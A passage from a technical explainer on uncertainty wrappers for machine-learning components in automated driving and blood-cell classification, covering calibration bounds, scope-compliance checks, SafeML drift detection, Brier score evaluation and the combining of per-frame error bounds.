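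In the blood study, dependence may have visibly impaired the wrappers. Jöckel and colleagues calibrated them on 2.3 million measured cells from only 33 blood samples. They summed the uncertainties of individual cells to get lower and upper limits for the share of each cell type in a new sample. Most of these ranges contained the true share, but some were too narrow. In one sample, the network misclassified a cluster of natural killer cells, a type of immune cell, and the wrapper marked only some of the errors as uncertain. Jöckel and colleagues suspect that the dependence between cells from the same sample contributed to this. They add that collecting independent cells would require an unrealistic number of blood samples.

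At a confidence level of 99 percent, 2.3 million independent cells without an error would give an upper bound of about 0.0002 percent on the error probability, whereas 33 independent samples without an error would give 13 percent. In an application like this one, the number of patients is a better measure of the strength of the evidence than the number of cells. A carmaker should likewise count different signs, roads, days and cameras, because a single faulty lens would affect all of the approaches filmed through it, even if there were a thousand.

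### A tree adjusted after calibration

The binomial formula also assumes that the developers chose the group before they saw its errors. Langford describes the test as a game in which a learner must commit to a classifier before a verifier draws the examples. In a wrapper, the developers must commit to both the model and the tree.

Suppose the developers notice that eight of the 10 misses in the leaf with 1,000 images happened at one junction, where they took 50 of the images. They add a condition that separates this junction from the rest. The remaining leaf now has two misses in 950 images, and the formula gives a bound of about 1.2 percent instead of 2.4. The new condition is sensible if the junction really is difficult. But some groups of 50 images will contain many errors by chance, and removing such a group after seeing the errors makes the rest look better than it is. The developers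 can keep the condition if they compute the bounds from fresh calibration data.

The union bound shows how quickly such searching reduces the confidence. If the developers try 20 possible groups on the calibration data and keep the one with the lowest bound, the guaranteed confidence falls from 99.9 percent to 98 percent. After 1,000 attempts, the union bound no longer guarantees any confidence, and a tree-growing algorithm can easily try thousands of thresholds. For the same reason, nobody should choose among several finished trees by comparing their bounds on the calibration data.

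Pruning by the number of calibration cases, as Groß and colleagues did, is much less of a problem because the rule depends on how many cases reach a leaf, not on whether the model was right in them. Retraining the model invalidates all the bounds, even if the new version has a lower overall error rate, because it may err on different images.

### Changed conditions

When the mixture of cases in a leaf changes, as in the example of low sun in winter, the developers can calculate how far the error rate could rise. Each kind of case contributes its own error rate multiplied by its share of the cases, so if no kind becomes more than twice as frequent, the leaf's error rate can at most double. A bound of 2.4 percent would then become 4.8 percent, which is still justified if the developers can defend the factor of two.

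No such factor exists for a kind of case that was absent from the calibration data. If road authorities introduced a stop sign with an electronic display, its share would rise from zero, and the old calibration data would contain no information about how often the model misses it. Raising the confidence level or adding more data from before the change would not help.

### Small leaves or large ones

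Small leaves describe the situation more precisely, but the gap between their observed error rate and the upper bound is larger. For an observed rate of 1 percent and a confidence of 99.9 percent, the bound is 8.9 percent with 100 cases, 2.4 percent with 1,000 and about 1.35 percent with 10,000. A further split is therefore worthwhile only if the error rates it separates differ by more than the increase in this gap.

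In the small tree above, the average of the four bounds, weighted by the number of cases, is 3.3 percent. Without a tree, the 50 misses in 3,000 images would give a single bound of 2.5 percent, so splitting raises the average bound. But if the car may rely on the camera alone only when the bound is below 1 percent, the single bound would rule this out for every image. The tree permits it for the 1,000 images of medium-sized signs in daylight, and for 1,200 once the developers have merged the two error-free leaves.

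The required bound thus gives a sensible minimum leaf size. At 99.9 percent confidence, a leaf needs at least 688 cases to have a bound of 1 percent or less, even if the model makes no errors there. A leaf with 200 cases cannot have a bound below 3.4 percent. Jöckel and colleagues used a minimum of 50 cases for three of their cell types, at 99 percent confidence, and a leaf of that size cannot have a bound below 8.8 percent. Such a leaf can still be useful for identifying a dangerous condition, since the car would not rely on the output there anyway.

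Large leaves, by contrast, can hide difficult cases, such as low sun, among easy ones. However, developers can merge two neighbouring leaves with similar error rates with little loss, provided they judge the similarity on the training data and not on the calibration errors.

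## Checking that the model is used within its intended scope

An uncertainty wrapper checks the scope separately because its decision tree assigns every image to a leaf, even an image from outside the target application scope. For example, darkness and sign width are as easy to measure in France as in Germany, so without this check, the wrapper for a stop-sign model intended for Germany would still look up a bound on the error probability in France.

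### Writing the scope down

Kläs treats an application scope as a statistical population, a set of things or events that share certain properties. Statisticians define a population by time, place and subject matter, and his example is the valid traffic signs that passenger cars encountered in Germany in 2016. Gerber and colleagues defined the scope of their pedestrian detector as a vehicle in a German urban environment, at various times and in many kinds of weather, with pedestrians at most 25 metres away. Groß and colleagues also required that the car be roadworthy.

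Developers can go through such a description phrase by phrase and look for a scope factor that the car can measure:

| Phrase in the scope | Possible scope factor | Check |
|---|---|---|
| "in Germany" | GPS position | Inside the border? |
| "urban" | Type of road on the map | Street in a built-up area? |
| "up to 25 metres" | Distance from radar | Below the limit? |
| "in 2016" | Date | Within the period? |
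| "valid traffic signs" | None | None at runtime |

The last row is a problem because no sensor shows whether a sign is still legally valid.

### From a scope factor to a probability

For a fixed limit, the scope compliance model usually gives an out-of-scope probability *s* close to 0 or 1, but measurement errors matter near the limit. If the GPS position has a standard error of 8 metres and places the car 8 metres inside the German border, the chance that the car is already in France is roughly 16 percent. At 40 metres, the chance is less than one in a million.

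Fixed limits cover only the departures from scope that the developers anticipated. For the others, Kläs suggests novelty detection, which measures how closely current inputs resemble the development data.

### The combined bound

The formula from the speed-limit example, *u* ≤ *q* · (1 − *s*) + *s*, combines *s* with the tree's bound *q*. It can also be written as

*u* ≤ 1 − (1 − *q*)(1 − *s*).

where the product is the lowest probability that the car is within the scope and the model's output is right. The formula doesn't assume that the two sources of error are independent, because *q* is already the error probability for use inside the scope.

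When both terms are small, the combined bound is almost exactly their sum, so the larger term dominates:

| Bound from the tree (*q*) | Out-of-scope probability (*s*) | Combined bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0% | 0.20% |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.30% |
| 0.2% | 1% | 1.20% |
| 0.02% | 1% | 1.02% |

In the last two rows, a tenfold improvement in *q* lowers the combined bound by less than a sixth. If the car may rely on the camera only when the bound is below 1 percent, no improvement to the model will meet this requirement while *s* is 1 percent.

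The assumption that every output outside the scope is wrong can be very pessimistic. If the model erred on only 5 percent of French signs, the true error probability in the third row would be at most about 0.25 percent, roughly a fifth of the bound. But the developers could not justify the 5 percent figure without representative French data, and with such data they could add France to the scope.

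### SafeML

SafeML, which Aslansefat and colleagues introduced in 2020, compares current inputs with the development data. Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 1)* explains how it works. During development, a program records the distribution of a feature, such as brightness, in the training data. While the car is driving, the program collects a batch of recent images and computes the distribution of the same feature in them.

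The program represents each distribution as a cumulative curve, which gives the share of images at or below each brightness value. It then measures the distance between the two curves. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the largest vertical gap between them, and the Wasserstein distance is the area between them. If 30 percent of the training images but 70 percent of the batch are darker than a certain value, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is at least 0.4. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the system can disregard the model's output or call an operator.

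The program needs a batch because small samples vary by chance. Even if nothing has changed, about one in 20 batches of 50 independent images will have a Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance above 0.19. With ten images per batch, about one in 20 will have a distance above about 0.4.

The original method came with no guidance on choosing the batch size or the threshold. *Keep your Distance* (2022) proposes a procedure for choosing both. The procedure gave a minimum of 120 samples on simulated data from a car, and a later version that assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution gave 140. *Q-SafeML* (2025), which adapts the method to quantum machine learning, still describes choosing the threshold as a challenge.

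### From a distance to an error rate

The wrapper's formula takes a number between 0 and 1, but SafeML outputs only a yes or no. In *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate*, Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2023) therefore fit a curve that converts the distance into an expected error rate. They set the estimate to 0 for distances below the smallest one seen during development and to 1 for distances above the largest.

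Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* demonstrates the method on German traffic signs with AlexNet, an image-recognition network. The researchers randomly selected half of the images. They applied one kind of corruption, such as blur, to the first three quarters of these and another, such as fog, to the last three quarters, so half of the selected images had both. From these images they formed 1,500 batches of 50, and the network's accuracy decreased from batch to batch.

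Individual pixels are poor features for such a comparison, so the researchers used the outputs of the network's second-to-last layer, condensed into a few components that retained at least 85 percent of the variation. For each batch, they measured the distance from the training data and the network's error rate, then fitted a quadratic curve to the results. The 1,500 batches contain 75,000 images, counting repeats. This is more than the traffic-sign collection contains, so some batches must share images and the batches are not independent observations.

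The researchers then applied the curve to ten batches of traffic signs and ten batches of house numbers from Google Street View. They repeated the demonstration with a person detector, using everyday photographs from the COCO collection as in-scope data and street scenes from Cityscapes as out-of-scope data:

| Task | Estimates for in-scope batches | Estimates for out-of-scope batches |
|---|---|---|
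| Traffic signs | 0 to 0.112 | 0.88 to 1.00 |
| Person detection | 0.012 to 0.152 | 0.434 to 0.466 |

The method separated the two kinds of data in every batch, but house numbers look very different from traffic signs. French or redesigned stop signs would have been a harder and more relevant test.

The in-scope values are also too high for the wrapper. If *s* were 0.112 and *q* 0.2 percent, the combined bound for a batch of ordinary German signs would be 11.4 percent. Seven of the ten traffic-sign batches received an estimate of exactly 0. That is no more useful for a safety argument, because no finite amount of data can justify an error probability of zero.

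Farhad and colleagues intend their estimate to serve as the scope term in an uncertainty wrapper, but that term should be the probability that the car is out of scope, and their curve gives the expected error rate of a batch. Suppose fog is within the scope and the model errs on 30 percent of foggy images. The tree already includes these errors in *q*. If the curve also gave 0.3 and the wrapper used this as *s*, the wrapper would count the same errors twice and the combined bound would be 51 percent.

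Farhad and colleagues also tested whether the curve works for corruptions they had not used to fit it. They fitted it on images with fog and frost, using a small network of their own, and tested it on images with motion blur and poor focus. The program had to reject batches in which the network was wrong on more than half of the images. With the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, it rejected all eight bad batches and five acceptable ones.

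This is encouraging but weak evidence. Even if the eight batches were independent, detecting all eight would show only, at 95 percent confidence, that the method misses at most 31 percent of such batches. Also, a batch counts as bad only if its error rate exceeds 50 percent, whereas the wrapper's bounds are often only a few percent.

### Late alarms and single images

A batch method reacts late because the batch still contains old images when conditions change. Suppose a batch of 50 French images has a Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance of 0.4 from the training data, and the alarm threshold is 0.19. After the car crosses from Germany into France, each French image that replaces a German one raises the distance by about 0.008, so the alarm comes after 24 French images. If the camera takes ten images of each sign, the car has already passed two signs and is approaching a third. When the car returns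 to Germany, the alarm continues for a while because the batch still contains French images.

A batch method also cannot assess a single input. Replacing one image in a batch of 50 changes the cumulative curve by at most 0.02, so a single unfamiliar sign among 49 ordinary ones will almost never trigger an alarm. An alarm applies to the whole batch, even if most of the images are harmless.

Normal driving can also cause false alarms. If 30 percent of the training images were taken at night, a batch from a night drive is at a distance of about 0.7 from the training data, even though night driving is within the scope. Farhad and colleagues drew their calibration images at random and shuffled each batch, but consecutive images from a real car usually show the same road in the same weather. A GPS check avoids these drawbacks because it needs only the current position.

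### No sample of everything outside

The wrapper's own developers raise a more fundamental objection. Kläs and colleagues name SafeML as an example of out-of-scope detection, but they know of no reasonable way to justify the performance of such advanced methods. The detector has to separate cases inside the intended scope from cases outside it, but the developers have representative data only for those inside.

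They can use these data to measure how often the detector raises a false alarm. With 10 false alarms in 1,000 independent in-scope batches, the binomial calculation gives an upper bound of 2.4 percent on the false-alarm rate at 99.9 percent confidence. But they cannot calculate a similar bound for missed out-of-scope cases, because no sample represents everything that might lie outside the scope.

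Suppose a detector recognises 99 percent of house numbers as out of scope but only 10 percent of redesigned stop signs. Its detection rate is about 90 percent on a test set of 900 house numbers and 100 redesigned signs, but about 19 percent if those counts are swapped. Neither figure indicates how well the detector would work on the road, where the car might encounter something in neither test set. Such tests can still show which of two detectors is better on the same data.

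Kläs and colleagues therefore count only checks whose effect developers can quantify, such as a GPS check. In their example, vehicles outside Germany account for half of all out-of-scope use, and the GPS check detects 99 percent of these cases, so it detects 49.5 percent of all out-of-scope use. They still recommend the more advanced detectors as a "last line of defense", but question whether to include them in a quantitative safety argument.

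This position is sensible, although experts still have to estimate what share of out-of-scope use consists of foreign trips. The objection also applies to the wrapper if its scope compliance model uses a similarity measure, since the resulting *s* has no justified confidence level. It is safest to let such a measure raise the expert estimate of *s* but never lower it. A missed detection then leaves the bound where the experts set it, and a false alarm only makes the car more cautious.

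Newer work extends these methods but does not remove the objection. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) brings SafeML into a probabilistic safety analysis. It also notes that DIN SPEC 92005, a German standard on uncertainty in machine learning, cites SafeML, although this citation does not establish a detection rate.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a monitor that discards the network's output when the features it normally relies on are absent from its internal representation. These features may be absent even when an image of a runway looks normal and the output is confident, so the monitor could reveal errors that a comparison of images would miss. It also works on single inputs. But developers would still need a representative out-of-scope sample to determine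 how often the features are present but the output is wrong. Unlike an uncertainty wrapper, the monitor requires access to the inside of the model.

### Drift over time

Even a car that never leaves Germany can gradually move out of the model's scope, because calibration data come from the past. Kläs reports that Germany introduced, changed or abolished more than 40 traffic signs in 2017. He calls a change in the relation between inputs and correct outputs *concept drift*, and considers it unavoidable in the long run for most models.

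SafeML can miss this kind of change because it compares only inputs. If a new law changed the meaning of an existing sign, the images would look the same and the distance would not increase, but the model's output would be wrong. To detect this, someone would have to follow changes in the law or regularly label new images and compare the labels with the model's outputs.

For this reason, Kläs and colleagues let the out-of-scope probability in their stop-sign example increase with time. They suggest estimating it from the past locations of the vehicle fleet, recorded images and the rate at which signs have changed. If experts expect *s* to rise from zero by 0.01 percentage points a month, it will reach 0.1 percent after ten months. A bound of 0.2 percent from the tree then becomes a combined bound of 0.3 percent.

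Developers can respond by retraining the model and recalibrating the wrapper on newer data. They can also give the wrapper an expiry date, after which it sets *s* to 1 until they recalibrate it on new data.

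## Testing whether the estimates can be trusted

Once the developers have computed the bounds and set up the scope check, they run the wrapper on the test data and compare its bounds with the errors the model makes. The bounds must not be too low, and they must differ enough between easy and hard cases to be useful to the car.

### Comparing the bounds with new errors

The most direct test checks the bound of each leaf separately. For example, one leaf in the small tree above has a bound of 2.4 percent. If 1,000 new images reached it and the true error rate were exactly 2.4 percent, the model would make 24 errors on average, and the probability of 41 or more would be less than 0.1 percent. So 41 errors would be strong evidence that the bound is too low, perhaps because the calibration images were correlated or the rain sensor has aged.

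However, the test is not very sensitive. If the true error rate were 3 percent, the bound would also be wrong, but 1,000 images would contain 41 or more errors only about 3 percent of the time. A wrapper that passes may therefore still have bounds that are somewhat too low.

A calibration plot, also called a reliability diagram, shows every leaf's stated error probability on the horizontal axis and its observed error rate on the vertical axis. The points of an ordinary probability forecast should lie close to the diagonal, but a wrapper's points should mostly lie below it because its estimates are upper bounds. A point well above the diagonal suggests that the leaf's bound is too low.

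A tree with 20 leaves gives at most 20 points on the diagram. Many other methods give almost every case its own estimate, so developers first have to sort the cases into bins, and the choice of bins can change the diagram. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted 86 rain forecasts for Niamey in Niger with 9, 10 and 11 bins and got three drastically different diagrams. They propose an algorithm that chooses the bins itself. It sorts the forecasts by size and merges neighbouring groups whenever the group with the higher forecast has the lower observed frequency. They also draw bands around the diagonal to show how far the points of a well-calibrated forecast would scatter by chance. The bands assume independent cases, so they would be too narrow for related cases such as ten pictures of the same stop sign.

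### The Brier score and its parts

To compare several wrappers, it helps to have a single number. Researchers at Fraunhofer IESE use the Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting. Let *u*ᵢ be the stated error probability for case *i*, and let *e*ᵢ be 1 if the model was wrong and 0 if it was right. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the two:

*bs* = (1/*n*) · Σ (*u*ᵢ − *e*ᵢ)².

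Lower scores are better. If the cases form groups with the same stated probability, such as the leaves of a tree, the score splits into three parts:

*bs* = *var* − *res* + *unr*.

*Variance* is *r*(1 − *r*), where *r* is the model's overall error rate, so it does not depend on the wrapper. *Resolution* is the average squared difference between each group's observed error rate and *r*. It is high if the groups separate easy cases from hard ones. *Unreliability* is the average squared difference between each group's stated probability and its observed error rate. Both averages weight the groups by size.

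Suppose a wrapper sorts ten images into two leaves of five. The model makes no errors in the first leaf and two in the second, so the observed rates are 0 and 40 percent, and *r* is 20 percent. The variance is 0.2 · 0.8 = 0.16. The table shows the scores for four sets of estimates:

| Estimate for leaf 1 / leaf 2 | Brier score | Resolution | Unreliability | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% / 50% | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0 |
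| 10% / 30% | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 20% / 20% | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100% / 100% | 0.80 | 0 | 0.64 | 0 |

The first two rows have the same Brier score, but a car is safer with the first. If a leaf has an error rate of 40 percent, an estimate of 50 percent makes the car a little too cautious, while an estimate of 30 percent lets it rely on the model too much. Gerber and colleagues therefore separately report *overconfidence*, the part of unreliability that comes from groups whose stated error probability is below the observed error rate.

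Wrappers deliberately introduce some unreliability by reporting a bound above the observed error rate. In the small tree's leaf for darkness, the bound was 7.8 percent and the observed rate was 5 percent. This gap makes the Brier score slightly worse. A higher confidence level widens the gap, so a wrapper at 99.99 percent confidence can score worse than one at 90 percent, even though it is safer.

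### Well calibrated but useless

The wrapper in the third row of the table has no unreliability because it gives every image the model's overall error rate, but that constant estimate can't help a car decide when to slow down. *Physics-Based Hybrid Machine Learning for Critical Heat Flux Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), a study from nuclear engineering, likewise calls estimates that stay constant over all inputs neither effective nor useful. The wrapper in the fourth row has no overconfidence because it treats every output as wrong, but a car relying on it could never use the model.

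A constant estimate equal to the overall error rate has a Brier score equal to the variance of the outcomes. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) uses this score as a benchmark that a useful forecast should beat, so the forecast's resolution must exceed its unreliability. Even good forecasts can fail to beat it. In the Niamey data, the European weather centre's rain forecasts scored 0.266, which is worse than the 0.244 a constant forecast would have scored.

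The European forecasts separated wet days from dry ones, but their probabilities were badly wrong. That fault is easier to fix than poor separation. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert explain that statistical correction can always improve reliability afterwards but cannot improve resolution. Likewise, recalibrating a wrapper on new data can correct its bound for "dry daylight", but separating the images with low sun from the rest requires a new quality factor, such as the position of the sun.

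### Smoother trees for detecting pedestrians

Gerber and colleagues used these measures to study the abrupt jumps between leaves. In an example on their slides, the estimate for a pedestrian rises from 16 to 43 percent when the distance changes from 11.450 to 11.451 metres. They looked for methods that would smooth such jumps without making the estimates worse or much harder to understand.

The researchers compared the ordinary tree with five alternatives. A *random forest* averages many trees, each grown on a random sample of the training data. A *fuzzy tree* sends a case down several branches at once, with weights that depend on how close the case is to each threshold. For a pedestrian at 8.76 metres, one such tree gave a weight of 0.5 to a leaf with an uncertainty of 38 percent, and 0.25 each to leaves with 8 and 24 percent, so the estimate was 27 percent. A *soft tree* is similar but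 derives its weights from an S-shaped curve. The last two average several fuzzy trees or several soft trees.

The model inside the wrapper was YOLOv3, a widely used object detector that other developers had trained on everyday photographs. Gerber and colleagues applied it to the images from the CARLA simulator without tuning it. They calibrated all six versions at a confidence of 99.99 percent and evaluated them on 400,884 cases from simulation sequences that were not in the calibration data.

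The variance was 0.2028, which corresponds to an error rate of about 28 percent. In the following table, the resolution is the variance minus what Gerber and colleagues call unspecificity. The other figures are theirs, rounded.

| Method | Brier score | Resolution | Unreliability | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tree | 0.1218 | 0.0818 | 0.0007 | 0.0000007 |
| Random forest | 0.1191 | 0.1964 | 0.1126 | 0.0592 |
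| Fuzzy tree | 0.1357 | 0.1903 | 0.1232 | 0.0762 |
| Several fuzzy trees | 0.1380 | 0.1988 | 0.1339 | 0.0861 |
| Soft tree | 0.1624 | 0.2028 | 0.1624 | 0.1066 |
| Several soft trees | 0.1628 | 0.2028 | 0.1628 | 0.1075 |

The ordinary tree did well, with a score 40 percent below that of a constant estimate and average overconfidence close to zero. The overconfidence could still be larger for some cases. If all of it came from 0.1 percent of the cases, about 400 pedestrians, the estimates for them would be 2.7 percentage points too low.

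The calibration and test data came from the same simulator and weather records, so the result confirms the bounds only when the conditions of use match those in the calibration data.

Random forests had the best Brier score, about 2 percent lower than the ordinary tree's, but their reported overconfidence was about 80,000 times the tree's. Gerber and colleagues therefore consider random forests less attractive in many cases. They conclude that all the smoother methods have better resolution than the ordinary tree but are biased toward overconfidence.

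### Why the reported overconfidence is doubtful

The figures for the soft tree look strange. Its resolution almost equals the variance, which would mean that it separates detected from missed pedestrians almost perfectly, yet its Brier score is one of the two worst in the table.

A likely explanation is the way the score was split. This is an inference from the published figures; Gerber and colleagues do not discuss it or mention sorting the estimates into bins. An ordinary tree gives the same estimate to every case in a leaf, so its groups are large. A soft tree gives nearly every case a slightly different estimate, so without bins nearly every case forms its own group, with an observed error rate of either 0 or 100 percent. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) shows that if all the estimates are distinct, resolution equals the variance and unreliability equals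 the whole Brier score. The soft tree's figures match this pattern, with an unreliability of 0.16238 and a Brier score of 0.16239.

The same effect appears with the ten images if the estimates of 10 and 50 percent are replaced with ten slightly different numbers, such as 10.0, 10.1 and 10.2 percent in the first leaf and 50.0, 50.1 and 50.2 percent in the second. This makes no practical difference to the car, and the Brier score is still about 0.13. But the resolution rises from 0.04 to 0.16 and the unreliability from 0.01 to about 0.13. Overconfidence rises from zero to about 0.05, because each of the two errors is now its own group, with an error rate of 100 percent and an estimate of about 50 percent. When every image has a different estimate, any estimate below 100 percent counts as overconfident if the model is wrong about that image.

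If this explanation is right, the soft tree's overconfidence of 0.1066 at an error rate of 28 percent corresponds to a typical estimate of about 39 percent for missed pedestrians. The rest of its score corresponds to about 28 percent for detected ones. These estimates would separate missed from detected pedestrians poorly, but they could be well calibrated. The pattern is weaker for the random forest and the fuzzy trees, probably because more of their cases share the same estimate.

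So the study does not establish whether the smoother methods are overconfident. The Brier scores are still valid, because they do not depend on any grouping. They show that the random forest was slightly better than the ordinary tree and the other four methods were worse. Gerber and colleagues chose the version of each method with the best Brier score but do not say which data they used for this. If they used the evaluation data, all the scores are slightly too favourable, and a lead of 2 percent could be partly due to this choice.

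A fair comparison would sort each method's estimates into, say, 20 bins of about 20,000 cases each and compare the average estimate in each bin with the observed error rate. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) notes that the choice of bins matters less in large datasets such as this one. The bins should not be too small, because chance variation in their observed error rates makes the resolution look better than it is. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* warns that it is misleading to judge a forecast only by reliability and resolution computed directly from a sample.

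Whatever such a comparison would find, the ordinary tree is also easier to defend in a safety argument because each of its bounds comes from a fixed group of calibration cases, to which the binomial formula applies. An estimate of 27 percent averaged from three leaves has no such group, so it is not a valid bound for that kind of case, even if the three original bounds are valid. The smoother methods are also harder to check by hand. In a fuzzy tree of depth eight, a single estimate can depend on up to 256 leaves.

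### Blood cells from 100 donors

Jöckel and colleagues tested wrappers on medical data, where error rates were much lower. Laboratories use flow cytometry to find out which types of cell a blood sample contains. Staff stain the cells with fluorescent antibodies, and a machine sends them past lasers one at a time and records the light from each. An expert then draws boundaries around groups of cells on a series of plots, which is called gating. Small neural networks can automate this classification.

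The data came from 100 healthy donors, with about 65,000 cells measured per donor. Jöckel and colleagues used 33 donors for training, 33 for calibration and 34 for testing. They built one network and one set of wrappers for each of four classes: lymphocytes (a group of white blood cells) and their subtypes B cells, T cells and natural killer cells.

The baseline wrapper used only the brightness of the stains, on the assumption that very dim or very bright cells are easier to classify than those in between. Jöckel and colleagues then tried further quality factors:

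- the density of cells around the cell in question on the plots
- the share of cells in the same cluster for which the network gave the same answer (homogeneity)
- the cell's brightness rank within its own sample
- the network's answer, either as a factor or by growing one tree for each answer

The first three quality factors are unusual because they depend on the rest of the blood sample as well as the single cell. The table compares the baseline with the variant that had the best Brier score. All scores are in units of 0.00001, and the error rates follow from the variance.

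| Cell type | Network's error rate | Variance | Baseline score | Best score | Overconfidence, baseline → best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lymphocytes | 0.47% | 468 | 311 | 255 | 2 → 6 |
| B cells | 0.18% | 182 | 11 | 10 | 1 → 1 |
| T cells | 0.10% | 97 | 48 | 39 | 1 → 1 |
| Natural killer cells | 0.66% | 656 | 511 | 429 | 14 → 24 |

Density helped most for lymphocytes, and density combined with homogeneity helped most for natural killer cells. For B and T cells, adding the network's answer was enough. The brightness rank did not help, and for natural killer cells it made the score worse than the baseline.

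The variant with the best Brier score did not always give the safest estimates. For natural killer cells, the best-scoring variant grew one tree for each answer, with a score of 429 and an overconfidence of 24. A variant with the same factors but a single tree scored 438, and its overconfidence was 10. A developer concerned with safety should prefer the single tree. However, Jöckel and colleagues give no margins of error, and with only 34 test donors, differences this small may be due to chance.

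The overconfidence is 0.00024, about 300 times that of the pedestrian tree, even though errors are about 40 times rarer here. It must be uneven across the cells, because an even spread would make every estimate 1.5 percentage points too low, which is more than the overall error rate. If it came from one percent of the cells, their estimates would be about 15 points too low. The lower confidence level of 99 percent may be part of the reason, but the dependence between cells from the same donor is a more likely cause.

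Some of the printed figures need checking. For T cells, the parts of the score do not add up to the total. For B cells, the Brier score of 0.0001 seems almost too good. It is possible only if most of the network's errors received an estimate above 50 percent. Reversing the network's answer whenever the estimate is above 50 percent would then cut its error rate from 0.18 to about 0.04 percent. Either the network makes a mistake that is very easy to recognise, or one of the figures is wrong.

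### From single cells to proportions

A doctor usually cares more about the proportion of each cell type than about any single cell. Jöckel and colleagues calculated limits for this proportion from the individual estimates. Suppose the network classifies 6,000 of 10,000 cells as lymphocytes, each with an uncertainty of 1 percent, and the other 4,000 as something else, each with an uncertainty of 2 percent. The lower limit is 6,000 · 0.99 = 5,940 lymphocytes, and the upper limit is 6,000 + 4,000 · 0.02 = 6,080. The sample therefore contains between 59.4 and 60.8 percent lymphocytes.

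These limits have a weaker basis than the bound for a leaf because they rest on average error rates, and a single donor's cells may be much harder to classify than average. The formula for the subtypes also divides both limits by the lowest possible number of lymphocytes, which can make the lower limit too high. With at least 600 natural killer cells in this example, the lower limit would be 600 / 5,940, or 10.1 percent. If the sample contained 6,080 lymphocytes, the proportion could be as low as 9.9 percent. The difference is small here but grows with the uncertainty about the number of lymphocytes.

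The ranges in the study were usually wider for samples in which the network was visibly wrong. Jöckel and colleagues examined three samples more closely. In sample 18, which had the misclassified cluster of natural killer cells, the range was too narrow. In sample 28, two groups of cells overlapped on the plots, so a new blood sample or different stains would have been necessary. In sample 26, the network was right, and the expert's boundary was inaccurate. The wrapper marked the cells there as uncertain because experts would usually have classified them differently from the network.

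As sample 26 illustrates, an "error" in this study is a disagreement with manual gating, which varies from one expert to another. A greater limitation is that every donor was healthy, although doctors use these proportions to look for immune disorders. Because all the samples came from the intended scope, the wrappers had no scope model and could not have flagged a patient's blood as unlike anything in the calibration data.

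### Who has tested uncertainty wrappers

Nearly all the published evidence comes from the group that developed the method. Kläs and Sembach, Gerber and colleagues, and Groß and colleagues all worked at Fraunhofer IESE. Jöckel and Kläs ran the 2021 benchmark against deep ensembles. For the blood study, they worked with three researchers from Fraunhofer IZI, a sister institute in Leipzig, and used data from University Hospital Leipzig. This brought in outside medical knowledge, but the wrapper's developers still built and evaluated it. The results aren't necessarily wrong, but developers know best how to make their own method work, and they choose the tasks they test it on.

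The only publicly described industrial application is the project with IAV. Fraunhofer IESE says it taught the company's staff the method in a series of workshops. Its account does not name the wrapped component or give any error rates, so readers cannot judge from it how well the bounds held.

A newer 30-month project, described on Fraunhofer IESE's *UncertAInty* page, brings together partners from industry, research and standardization to contribute to ISO/IEC TS 25223, a planned international specification on uncertainty in AI systems. A common specification could make wrappers from different companies easier to compare. The project description contains no test results.

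Like the Dirichlet wrapper of 2019, SPROUT is easily mistaken for an independent test of the Fraunhofer wrappers because it is called a "safety wrapper". Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli developed it at the University of Florence and described it in *Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers* (2023). It combines several uncertainty measures to identify outputs that are probably wrong. Good results for SPROUT or the Dirichlet wrapper would not be evidence that the bounds from a Fraunhofer wrapper hold.

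*Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (2024) reports an independent replication of three other methods for judging a model's reliability in use. The researchers reran the published tools, listed the problems they encountered, tried the methods on new kinds of data and published their own code and results. No comparable study of the uncertainty wrapper appears to exist as of October 2026.

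Outside researchers could start with the pedestrian study, since the simulator, the detector and the German weather records are publicly available. They could group the estimates of all six methods in the same way to check whether random forests are really overconfident. They could then apply the calibrated wrappers to real street images with known distances and weather.

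## Estimating uncertainty over a sequence of inputs

A car approaching a stop sign takes many pictures of it, and an ordinary uncertainty wrapper bounds the error probability for each picture separately. But the car makes only one decision per sign, so it needs a single bound for the conclusion it draws from all the pictures. Many hazards also depend on a series of errors. *The missing link* (2021), which develops a safety argument for perception in automated driving, gives the example of a car that repeatedly misjudges the position of an oncoming vehicle, so it miscalculates the vehicle's speed and makes a dangerous left turn. Tests on single pictures give only the error rates for single pictures, so developers need a formula that links these rates to the probability of the whole series of errors.

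### Why multiplying the error probabilities fails

Suppose a car's camera records ten frames of a stop sign, and the model misses the sign in 2 percent of all frames. If the errors were independent, the probability of missing it in all ten would be 0.02¹⁰, or about one in 10¹⁷.

Now suppose that all the misses come from a dirty lens, which occurs on 2 percent of approaches and spoils every frame. The model still misses the sign in 2 percent of frames, but it misses all ten frames in 2 percent of approaches. The product of the ten per-frame miss probabilities is therefore too low by a factor of about 2 · 10¹⁵.

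If the wrapper could measure the dirt, the decision tree would put these frames in their own leaf with a bound near 100 percent, and multiplying the bounds would be safe. Multiplication fails because errors share causes that the tree does not separate. In the earlier example of low sun, the model missed 8 percent of signs in a fifth of the cases and 0.5 percent in the rest, an average of 2 percent. Even if the frames were independent for a given position of the sun, the probability of ten misses in a row would be about 200,000 times the product of the averages.

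### Product, minimum and maximum

Groß and colleagues compare three simple rules for combining the bounds of several frames. For three frames with bounds of 8, 4 and 2 percent, as the car gets closer to the sign, the rules give the following results:

| Rule | Their name for it | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Product | naïve | 0.0064% |
| Minimum | opportune | 2% |
| Maximum | worst-case | 8% |

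The product is biased towards overconfidence, and the bias grows with every frame.

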